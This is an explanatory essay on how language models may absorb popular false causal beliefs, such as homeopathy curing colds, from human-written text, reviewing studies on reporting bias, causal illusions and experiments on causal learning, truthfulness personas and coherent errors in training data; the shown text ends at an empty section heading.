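# How language models inherit folk causal misconceptions from human explanations

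## Folk causal errors and how they get into written explanations

Much of what large language models learn about causes comes from explanations that people wrote, such as online forum posts about why a cold went away or articles about why prices rose. Some of these explanations are wrong, and some of the wrong ones are popular enough to appear repeatedly. A model trained on them may repeat them, and a person who checks the model's answers may miss the error because they hold the same belief.

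A *folk causal misconception* is a false belief about what causes what that many people hold despite good evidence against it. A standard example is the belief that homeopathy works. *Illusions of causality* (Matute et al., 2015), a review of twenty years of experiments, cites many reports that found homeopathy had no effect on patients' health beyond placebo, and a survey in which 34% of Europeans believed that it works.

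Simplifications don't count as misconceptions. "Smoking causes lung cancer" leaves out the fact that most smokers never get the disease, but a smoker who quits because of it does lower their risk. A rough test for borderline cases is whether acting on the statement has the effect it implies. The claim that a homeopathic pill shortens a cold fails this test, because taking the pill doesn't help. The definition also excludes answers to questions on which experts disagree, such as how many jobs a modest rise in the minimum wage eliminates, if any. Rare errors are excluded too. A student who writes that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin D has the cause wrong, but almost nobody shares the mistake, and other texts on scurvy will outweigh it.

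Folk causal errors can be errors of content or errors of pattern. An error of content is one false belief about one cause, such as the belief that a particular remedy cures colds. An error of pattern is a way of reasoning that produces false beliefs on any subject. People assume that when one event follows another, the first caused the second. They pick one cause where many were at work, as in the old claim that 88 percent of workplace accidents come from workers' unsafe acts. They also credit remedies for recoveries that would have happened anyway. People reach for a remedy when they feel worst, and most then return toward normal whatever they take, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The distinction matters for correcting a model, because a model can learn the sentence "homeopathy does not work" and still treat recovery as evidence of a cure when a user asks about a remedy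 that nobody has debunked yet.

### A pill that does nothing

Suppose 200 people have the same illness, and half of them take a pill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, use these numbers:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Took nothing | 40 | 60 |

Psychologists summarise such a table with *delta P*, the probability of the outcome when the supposed cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. Call the cells in the top row *a* and *b* and those in the bottom row *c* and *d*. Then

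ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.

A positive value suggests that the pill helps and a negative one that it harms. When delta P is zero, the data show a *null contingency*: the outcome is equally common with and without the supposed cause. A person who sees a causal link anyway has an *illusion of causality*. (Delta P measures the pill's effect only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If sicker people took the pill, equal recovery rates could hide a real benefit, which is why clinical trials assign patients at random.)

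Suppose some of these people write about their illness online. The shares below are invented, but people who took a pill and got better probably write more often, because they have a story to tell.

| Group | People | Share who write | Written accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pill, recovered | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Took the pill, did not recover | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Took nothing, recovered | 40 | 5% | 2 |
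| Took nothing, did not recover | 60 | 5% | 3 |

All 28 accounts are true, and the pill has no effect. But a reader who collects them finds that 20 of the 23 people who took the pill recovered (87%), compared with 2 of the 5 who took nothing (40%), so Delta P in the written record is 0.47.

The distortion remains because people who recovered without the pill don't review it. If they wrote as eagerly as people who recovered after taking it, both rates would be 20 out of 23 and the difference would be zero again.

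### How much selective reporting distorts the record

De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling's *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014) compares Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trials in which participants received the same book. Of 1,359 reviews, 587 gave both a weight change and a time period. After six months, reviewers reported an average loss of about 25 kg, while trial participants had lost about 7 kg. Among the reviewers, 93% (64 of 69) reported losing 10 kg or more, compared with 27% (19 of 71) of the participants in one trial.

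Fake reviews probably do not explain the gap, since it stayed about the same size in every period from 1996 to 2012. Exaggeration and persistence may each explain some of it. A reviewer who describes six months of dieting has usually stuck to the diet for six months, whereas a trial also counts people who gave up. This difference in persistence is also a selection effect, because people who quit in the third week have little reason to come back and write about it.

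The same bias appears in reviews of products that work to some degree. In de Barra's follow-up, *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, reviewers of the weight-loss pill Orlistat lost about 14 kg, compared with 7 kg in trials, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Don't believe the hype!*. For Benecol, a cholesterol-lowering product, the average drop in cholesterol was more than three times larger in reviews than in trials.

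Selective reporting can make a worse treatment look better than a good one, as De Barra and colleagues proved. Let d(x) be how often a treatment leads to outcome x, and let f(x) be the probability that a person with that outcome reports it, where f rises as outcomes improve. Readers then see outcomes in proportion to d(x)f(x) instead of d(x). For any treatment, one can construct a strictly worse one whose reported average is higher. Suppose four patients take a good treatment; three improve, one stays the same, and all four report their outcomes. Four others take a worse treatment; three improve and report it, while one deteriorates and does not. All the reports about the worse treatment describe improvement, compared with three in four for the good one. Bloodletting may have kept its reputation in a similar way, since the patients it killed could not report their outcomes.

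Product reviews are only one source of such text. Advertisers of miracle cures describe customers who got better and leave out people who got better without the product. Press officers introduce a different error when they present a correlation as a cause. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found this exaggeration in 22% of the press releases it examined. The professional literature also has biases. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, found selective reporting of trials or results across 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments, tests and preventive measures. Medical journals are still a far better guide than Amazon reviews, but a model that relied on them completely would inherit some of the same bias.

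### Why people believe it in the first place

People often misjudge causes even when they have all the relevant data. In the usual experiment, a participant plays a doctor and sees the records of about 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. Some took a drug, some did not, and some in each group recovered. At the end, the participant rates the drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective).

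Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, showed people 24 patients who took a headache drug and 24 who did not. In each group, 18 recovered, so the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 0, but the average rating was about 53. When asked why the untreated patients recovered, 88% of participants said the illness had run its course. When asked about the treated patients, only 24% gave the drug no credit.

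Matute and colleagues report that the illusion is strongest when the outcome and the supposed cause are both common. Many people then take the remedy and recover, and those cases are given more weight than any others. So the illusion should be strong for complaints that usually clear up by themselves, such as colds and many kinds of back pain. It should also be strong for remedies without side effects, because people take them constantly and rarely find out what happens when they stop. In one experiment the review describes, participants gave a useless drug to more patients when it had no side effects, and ended up believing in it more.

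Lovibond and colleagues raised a serious objection to calling these judgements errors. Participants may reasonably doubt that the two groups were alike, since perhaps only the severe cases got the drug. To test this, Barreiro and colleagues told half their participants that a coin toss decided who got the drug, and showed them the coin each time. Ratings did not fall (they averaged 54.5 with the coin and 52.5 without), and a second experiment that also explained the point of random assignment gave the same result. These results weaken the objection a good deal. The size of the illusion is less certain than its existence, because a scale from 0 to 100 may pull answers toward 50, and ratings are lower in studies where people can rate a drug as harmful.

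Medical training does not seem to stop people from believing that a useless drug works, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute had 118 physicians treat fictitious patients, 70% of whom recovered with or without the drug. An AI system had supposedly sorted the patients by how well they would respond. The physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for patients with the favourable label and 47.2 for the others. Some deference to the label may have been sensible, since the disease was invented and the physicians could not draw on what they knew, but even the lower rating was well above zero.

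Teaching reduces causal illusions, up to a point. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) tested a lesson with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools. Instructors first persuaded pupils that a metal ring improved their physical and mental performance (90% thought it worked at least a little), then revealed the trick and explained what a fair comparison would have required. The illusion was 0.48 standard deviations weaker in pupils who had taken the lesson than in those who had not. Pupils who had taken it still recognised a drug that worked, so they had not simply become sceptical of everything. Six months later, on a new task about mutating aliens, about half of the effect remained.

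Shorter instruction has a smaller effect. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024), Chow, Goldwater and colleagues explained to participants why drug trials include untreated patients. Across two experiments, this lowered ratings of a useless drug by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and where recovery was common, participants still rated the drug well above zero. In *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025), Vinas, Blanco and Matute offered participants up to £2 on top of a £1 fee for an accurate rating, with no detectable benefit. Telling participants what to compare did reduce the illusion, mainly among those with a generous drug budget, who were most prone to it. This suggests that the illusion comes more from missing a comparison than from carelessness. If so, most people who write "it worked for me" are sincere,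 and a confident, honest tone is a poor guide to whether their explanation is true.

### From text to model to overseer

A language model first learns from these explanations in *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. This training rewards the model for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. If writers who took a pill and felt better usually credit the pill, the model predicts their text more accurately by crediting the pill too.

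Afterwards, in *post-training*, developers shape the model's answers, often by having people or automated graders rate them and training the model toward answers that score well. This can remove a popular error if the raters recognize it, or reinforce it if they make the same error.

An *imitative falsehood* is a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in its training text. The model has learned a wrong pattern, whereas a slip in arithmetic or a guess about something obscure comes from failing to learn a pattern. An *inherited misconception* is a folk causal misconception that a model reproduces because its training text or its human ratings favoured it.

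The error starts when a person misjudges a cause and writes the explanation down. A model is trained on the text and repeats the explanation in an answer. An *overseer*, a person or another model that checks answers during training or in use, reads the answer and finds it plausible. If the overseer also accepts the false claim, the model and the overseer have a *shared error*.

More text does not automatically correct the mistake. Matute and colleagues ran a simple learning algorithm on null-contingency data, and its estimate of the link rose at first, then fell back toward zero as cases accumulated. But that algorithm also received the untreated patients' records. If people wrote ten times as many accounts of the useless pill at the same rates as before, delta P would still be 0.47.

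None of these steps is certain. Training text also contains trial reports and public health pages that contradict the reviews, and a model may learn from those instead. A more basic doubt is that a model has never had a cold or felt better after a pill. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that three language models rated treatments above zero on null-contingency data, but they note that people usually form illusions of causality through direct experience, whereas models should pick up biases that show in language. This suggests that errors of content, which people state outright, should pass into models more easily than errors of pattern, which a model would have to pick up from the way people argue.

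## How a language model learns causes from text

A model can pick up the belief that a homeopathic pill cures colds from at least three kinds of text. A writer may state that the pill cures colds, explain a particular recovery ("My cold cleared up because I took the pill"), or report only taking the pill on Monday and feeling well by Thursday, in which case the model infers the link. The evidence is strongest for the first kind, direct statements of cause. For explanations and sequences of events, it comes mostly from small, artificial experiments.

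### Causes that writers state outright

Observation alone usually can't settle what causes what. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of chocolate. Countries that eat more of it have more Nobel laureates per head (r = 0.79), probably because wealth raises both. Suppose three fair coin tosses decide whether a country is rich, whether it likes chocolate and whether it has good universities. Rich countries that like chocolate eat a lot of it, and rich countries with good universities win many prizes. Then a quarter of all countries win many prizes, but half of the heavy chocolate eaters do. If every country had to eat a lot of chocolate, the share winning many prizes would still be a quarter, though someone with only the first two figures might expect chocolate to double a country's chances.

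A person who has read that wealth explains the pattern can get this right without seeing any figures. Zečević and colleagues argue that language models do the same. A model learns which words occur together, but some of those words describe causes, so it can answer a question about an intervention by recalling a sentence. The researchers call such models "causal parrots" and conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the causal fact. They point out that such a model will also learn false causal claims.

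Kıcıman and colleagues reported more encouraging results the same year. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in their work GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets, using the names of the variables instead of the measurements. One dataset tests whether a model can tell which variable causes the other in pairs such as altitude and temperature. But Kıcıman and colleagues also found that GPT-4, given part of that dataset's table, could reproduce 61% of the rest, so the dataset was probably in its training data.

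Zečević and colleagues' results were mixed. When they asked GPT-4 about every pair of variables in five known causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects), its F1 scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false links. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 questions about short causal chains, including some about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". The prompt gave the individual links in these chains, but the conclusions about invented things could not have come from training text.

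Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors, later helped test how much of the early success came from memorized benchmarks. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4 the name of a standard benchmark graph and a list of its variables, and asked for the arrows between them. The answers were perfect for three small graphs. A model could get some of these arrows from general knowledge, such as the fact that smoking causes lung cancer, without having seen the graph. But when given only a graph's name, models also listed its variables without error for three of the six graphs, which is harder to explain without memorization.

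Scores fell on more recently published graphs. One method that uses a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, a well-known graph about lung disease, and 0.54 on a new graph of similar size about Alzheimer's disease. Some of that drop may be because the Alzheimer's graph was harder to get right. The experts who drew it disagreed a good deal, and an arrow needed support from only two of the five.

Newer papers suggest that language models have memorised some benchmarks but not others. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano could reproduce the Asia graph almost perfectly but little or nothing of four others. *DMCD* (2026), which presents a method combining a language model with statistical tests, reports no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results. Its probes included asking the model to complete sentences from the benchmark papers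 and to name the paper behind each dataset. A model could fail both of these probes even if it had read many times that smoking causes lung cancer.

For misconceptions, it matters more whether repetition leads a model to accept a causal claim than whether the model has memorised a test. Feng and colleagues could check this directly because the training text of two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, is public. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times. Both models were more accurate about causal links that their training text mentioned more often.

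That correlation could arise simply because famous links are easier. So Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal links between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. The links were neither true nor false, so the model could learn them only from the inserted text. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions, and adding reversed or negated versions lowered the model's confidence.

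Feng and colleagues also found that correct causal statements outnumber incorrect ones by about 12 to 1 when matched by exact wording. Their examples of incorrect statements are true ones reversed, and hardly anyone believes that lung cancer causes smoking, so the ratio could be very different for claims about popular remedies.

A language model probably learns little from a single mention of a causal claim. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether seven small, older models could classify sentences from medical abstracts by the kind of claim each one made: a direct cause, a hedged cause, a correlation or none of these. Six of the models had been trained on some of the sentences, and their accuracy on those differed by less than 1.5 percentage points from their accuracy on new ones. The models were close to guessing throughout, so the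 test could hardly have shown a benefit from earlier exposure. But the paper also cites earlier work in which reliable recall took more than a hundred exact repetitions. A popular misconception can easily reach that number, unlike one student's odd theory about scurvy.

Repetition may affect what a model learns even when the sentences don't state the claim. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, studied whether models answer with the name that appears most often near the subject. For example, Chicago is the place mentioned most often with Barack Obama, so a model might give it as his birthplace. Across 32 older models, they estimated that such co-occurrence influenced the answers. If newer models are still affected in this way, an article explaining that vaccines do not cause autism could slightly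 strengthen a model's association between the two.

### Explanations of particular events

Someone who takes a pill for a cold usually also rests, drinks tea and waits four days. Any of these could explain the recovery equally well, but a person who says "it was the pill" credits only one.

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) built a situation of this kind. A simulated agent moved around a room of objects and earned a reward for choosing the right one. During training, the right object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also had to predict short explanations of the task, which always named the same feature for any one agent.

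The researchers then separated the features, so that one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose colour, which was the easiest feature to learn. Agents trained with explanations chose the explained feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it over the other two.

The agents had to predict the explanations, as a language model predicts text in pretraining, to benefit from them. Receiving them as extra input did not help. Explanations picked at random, without regard to the room, did not help either, but "It was the pill" does fit the scene it explains. No explanation in the experiment was false, since all three features accompanied the reward, so the result doesn't show that an agent would follow an explanation against the evidence. However, a single story about a cold rarely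 contains evidence against the pill.

These agents learned by trial and error, but a language model in pretraining learns only from existing text. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with agents that only imitated recordings of an expert, and explanations had the same effect on them.

The later paper also has the more hopeful result that a passive learner can learn a method for finding causes. In each episode, five variables influenced one another in a new pattern. The agent trained on recordings of an expert who first changed each variable to see its effects, then used the findings to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. Variable D did not affect variable E in any of the recordings. The researchers then gave the agent systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. The agent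 ran the experiments, found the link and earned close to the best possible reward.

A similar experiment tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. After seeing four worked examples, the model had to choose experiments that would reveal which feature of some objects mattered. It could succeed even when that feature had never mattered in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

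Lampinen and colleagues offer this as a reply to the parrot argument. The results in a scientific paper are still experimental results when somebody reads them, and the internet contains many descriptions of people trying things and seeing what happened. This seems right, and it makes the claim that models can only recite hard to defend. (The systems were small, though, and the agent had to be able to act once training was over.)

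The recordings also came from an expert. Someone who takes a pill, feels better and credits the pill demonstrates a bad method for finding causes. These studies did not include such demonstrators, but there is no obvious reason why a learner that only imitates would favor the better method. So models might learn bad methods for finding causes as well as false claims about them.

### Events told in order

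Many accounts of events don't include a cause. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model infers one anyway. The researchers used invented events because the model might already have read about the causes of real ones.

1. They generated a hidden causal graph of 100 events, known only as event1 to event100. Every cause came before its effects.
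2. They wrote 40,000 short passages about these events, using sentences such as "event67 occurred prior to event71". The passages did not state that any event caused another.
3. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on 36,000 of the passages, which is known as fine-tuning.
4. They picked pairs in which X did cause Y according to the hidden graph, and compared how probable the model found three statements: that X causes Y, that Y causes X, and that neither causes the other. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

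In one version, every training sentence mentioned the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y", and in another, the later event came first, as in "Y followed X". The table shows how often the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, chose the correct answer.

| Training sentences | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

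Both test wordings mean the same thing, so a model that had learned anything about the events should score about the same on both. This model instead tended to choose the sentence that named the events in the order it had usually seen. After seeing "X preceded Y", it usually chose "X is caused by Y", which reverses cause and effect. Joshi and colleagues call this the *position heuristic*. An experimenter who had tried only the first wording would have reported 93% accuracy and might have concluded that the model understood the events.

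Larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, did the same. Reversing the order of mention in even a tenth of the training sentences greatly reduced the problem. Ordinary text probably varies the order enough to avoid it in most cases. Joshi and colleagues looked up 40 familiar causal pairs in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found that when the two words appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time. The position heuristic therefore seems most likely to mislead a model about pairs that writers nearly always mention in the same order.

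Once the order of mention was random, the models made a more human mistake, the *post hoc fallacy*. All three sizes tended to conclude from "X preceded Y" that X caused Y, which does not follow. When the only options were that X causes Y or that it doesn't, the smallest model chose the causal claim 71% of the time, and the larger models made the mistake more often. The smallest model did correctly rule out that Y caused X in 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

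The evidence for this fallacy is weaker than it looks. In every test pair, X was a cause of Y in the hidden graph, so the conclusion was true even though a statement about timing could not justify it. Causally linked events also tended to appear in the same passages, which may have given the model a legitimate clue. A test on pairs in which Y followed X but X did not cause Y would have been more convincing.

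The options also left out "cannot tell", which is the right answer when a reader knows only the order of events. This affects how to interpret the remedy Joshi and colleagues tried. They added statements about which events did and did not cause others, then tested pairs of events that these statements had not covered. The model now tended to answer that there was no causal link, which they count as a fix. But the events in those pairs were causally linked too, so the model had partly replaced one unjustified conclusion with another.

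Joshi and colleagues also trained models on counterfactual statements, which describe what would have happened otherwise. On most accounts of causation, X is a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. The smallest model drew that conclusion only 28.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and the larger ones did no better than chance. They did improve at ruling out a cause when told that Y would have happened anyway. That is encouraging, because people who credit the pill with curing their cold need to learn that the cold would have gone anyway.

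If these results carry over to ordinary text, a model can acquire a causal error that no document states. Suppose the 28 accounts of the useless pill in the previous section state only what each writer took, if anything, and whether they then got better. Every account is true and none makes a causal claim, but a model that treats sequence as cause could still learn from them that the pill works. Removing false statements from the training text would not prevent this, and someone searching the text for the source of the error might find nothing. Most popular remedies also attract many explicit claims and denials, which probably influence the model more.

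Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, and the closest recent work studies how models interpret prompts rather than what they learn in training. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that some models are worse at judging causes when the prompt mentions the effect first, especially if the text only implies the causal link. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that predicting text word by word makes this confusion more likely, because the order of words in a sentence need not match the order of cause and effect.

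The strongest models may be less prone to such errors. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 models and 142 people short everyday scenes to complete. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models often answered that it gets warmer, presumably because turning on a stove usually heats the soup. Across all the scenes, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people, and their answers resembled people's less than some weaker models' answers did. However, the soup scene includes a clue that the usual sequence doesn't apply, and a story about someone who takes a pill and recovers usually doesn't.

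## What a model learns when texts contradict each other

People both praise and debunk popular remedies, so a model's training text usually includes claims that homeopathic pills cure colds and claims that they don't. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traces models' false statements back to their training text, notes that the right and wrong versions of a fact sometimes both appear in that text. Its example is Barack Obama's birthplace, which news articles correctly give as Hawaii and conspiracy websites give as Kenya. Which version a model repeats depends on how often each one appears, whose writing the model is imitating, and possibly whether the errors follow a rule.

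### How often each version appears

Repetition helps models learn both causal claims and ordinary facts. In *NanoKnow* (2026), small models were more than twice as accurate on quiz questions when the answers were common in their training text as when they were rare. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same pattern across many languages.

Those studies counted correct answers but did not examine competing false ones. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four models further on text that gave two different answers to the same question. The models gave the two answers almost equal probability. For GPT-2 XL, the averages were 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for the answer when the text did not conflict. A model that always gives its most likely answer would pick one of the two almost arbitrarily, and a user would see no sign that its sources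 disagreed.

### Whose writing the model imitates

Models give some texts more weight than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles. They trained Llama 2 on the biographies and checked which version it assigned a higher probability. The newspaper version beat the novel version in 64% of comparisons and the social media version in 61%, where 50% would mean no preference. Correctly spelled text also beat misspelled text.

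The model's preference for newspapers over novels seems to come from agreement with the majority rather than good judgement. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues attributed biographies to made-up newspapers and arranged for most other texts to support one group of newspapers. The model came to favour that group's claims about new people as well. The researchers also reversed the preference for newspapers over novels by making nine in ten supporting texts agree with the novels. So a formal style helps a model only as long as formal texts are usually right, and it can mislead the model when a press release presents a correlation as a cause.

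*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader version of this idea. It defines a *persona* as a group of writers who share features such as style and beliefs. If truthful writers resemble one another, a model can learn to recognise them and predict true statements from them, even on new subjects. The model can also learn to predict false statements from writers who are often wrong.

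The researchers tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular falsehoods. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether an answer would be true before the model began writing it. The researchers then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, truthful answers fell to 10%. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality should not teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general than individual facts.

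The model may have learned something fairly shallow. Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, and "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues point out. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, the same training raised truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers clearly lowered the figure, to 31%. In this experiment, at least, it was easier to make a model less truthful across subjects than more truthful.

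A second experiment, with arithmetic, shows what a persona needs in order to form. Joshi and colleagues invented several writers who used unfamiliar symbols for operations. Each symbol had a correct meaning, such as addition, and an incorrect one, such as subtraction. In one training set, some writers used nearly every symbol correctly and others used nearly every symbol incorrectly. In another, each writer used some symbols correctly and others incorrectly, and different writers mostly got different symbols right.

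The researchers then had the trained model predict what a writer would do with a symbol the writer had never used. With the first set of data, the model predicted that reliable writers would be right again and unreliable ones wrong again. With the second, its predictions did not follow this pattern, and it tended to predict wrong answers even from a writer who had used every other symbol correctly. Folk misconceptions closely resemble the second case, because many people who are careful and well informed about most things still believe that a remedy cured their cold. Being right about other subjects is therefore a weak sign that they are right about this one.

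Personas need not depend on style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. The models first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, because a false first statement made a false second one more likely. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, showed a related effect when the probability it gave to the correct ending of a third sentence was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

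Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this clustering in news articles, where events labelled false occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. But an event was labelled false if the article reported that it had not happened, so the figure probably reflects denials more than mistakes. A bigger limitation for popular misconceptions is that the "true" answer in their tiny models was the most frequent one. A model that learned truth this way would treat a popular error as true and its correction as probably false.

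### Knowing that people believe something

Many people believe that homeopathic pills cure colds, and a good model should learn this fact. It also needs to learn what believers say in order to predict a forum post by one of them, or to help a novelist write such a character. It has inherited the misconception only if it presents the pills as a cure in its own answers, or gives advice that assumes they work.

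A model can represent both versions at once. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the model's internal activity contained both the correct and incorrect answers, whichever writer it was imitating. A classifier could recover the correct answer from this activity at least 92% of the time and the incorrect one at least 79% of the time. It could recover the answer to an unrelated operation less than half the time. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that suited the writer.

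If large models do the same, correcting a popular error may require little new knowledge, only a change in which answer the model picks. That would explain why Alpaca improved as much from a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions as from four-fifths, and why human ratings in post-training can have a large effect, for better or worse. However, the model would still hold the popular answer, and a prompt written as if by someone who believes it could bring it out.

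### Errors that follow a rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether a model still favours the right answer when right and wrong answers appear equally often and in the same style. Krestnikov trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

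In one condition, the wrong solutions contained random slips. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next would contain a different mistake. In the other condition, the wrong solutions contained *coherent errors*, meaning they applied the same false rule every time. For instance, every solution that multiplied out a bracket might use a(b + c) = ab + c.

The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. This can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all solutions in the training texts are correct and the other half are split equally among four wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. The correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model is as likely to give a wrong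 answer as the correct one.

Krestnikov instead uses the *aggregate share*, which adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong)) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5.

A share of 50% therefore means no preference, however many forms the error takes. The table compares the two measures.

| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer beats one wrong answer | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: share when lengths match |
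|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models preferred the correct answer, but by 9 points instead of the 37 that the pairwise test suggests. A second set of problems gave almost the same share at that size (59.4%). The smaller models' low shares are harder to interpret because small models also put some probability on answers that never appeared in training. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any false rule scored only 64%.

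The preference also persisted when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, copying frequencies would give correct solutions a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter models reached 36%.

The models showed no preference for the correct answer over coherent errors at any size. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter text more probability. When Krestnikov kept only problems whose solutions had equal length, the shares came close to 50%.

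The difference also showed in the models' written answers. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 53% of new problems, compared with 36% for those trained with coherent errors. Some of that gap arises because random errors spread probability over different wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one with well under half of the total probability. But users normally see only one answer, so the gap would matter to them whatever caused it.

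#### What the current version withdraws

The paper's first version argued that compression explains these results. On this account, training favours whatever lets a model describe its data briefly. A correct rule is shorter than a list of a thousand unrelated mistakes, each of which needs its own entry. But a false rule can be as short as the correct one, in which case training would favour neither.

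The main evidence came from giving each type of problem two false rules instead of one and choosing between them at random. The correct answer then won 79% of comparisons instead of 47%, but only because the second rule split the probability of the wrong answers. The correct answer's aggregate share hardly changed (47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two), so the higher win rate is weaker support than it first appeared.

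A cleaner experiment used one false rule that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If models disfavoured longer rules, the correct answer's share should have risen with the length of the false rule. In the 86-million-parameter models, it instead fell from 55.6% with the shortest rule to 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% with the longer ones. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the work and a possible interpretation, but the experiments do not establish it as the cause. The current version of the paper also withdraws the claims that models prefer coherent errors to correct answers and that the preference against random errors exists at every model size.

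The 55.6% result is an exception to the main finding, because that rule was as coherent as any other and the models still favoured the correct answer. Unlike the other false rules, it changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but perhaps the remaining multiplications gave the models extra examples of the correct rule.

The share did depend on whether a model could predict the error. In a later experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. When the training text picked one at random, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer a share of 54% to 57%. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a pattern a model could learn, the share fell to between 43% and 45%.

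This result is weaker than it sounds because the correct answer still beat the selected wrong answer by roughly two to one. The rest of the share that the correct answer lost went to other wrong answers, which may only reflect greater uncertainty in these models' arithmetic. The two sets of training text also contained different problems.

### From false rules to folk beliefs

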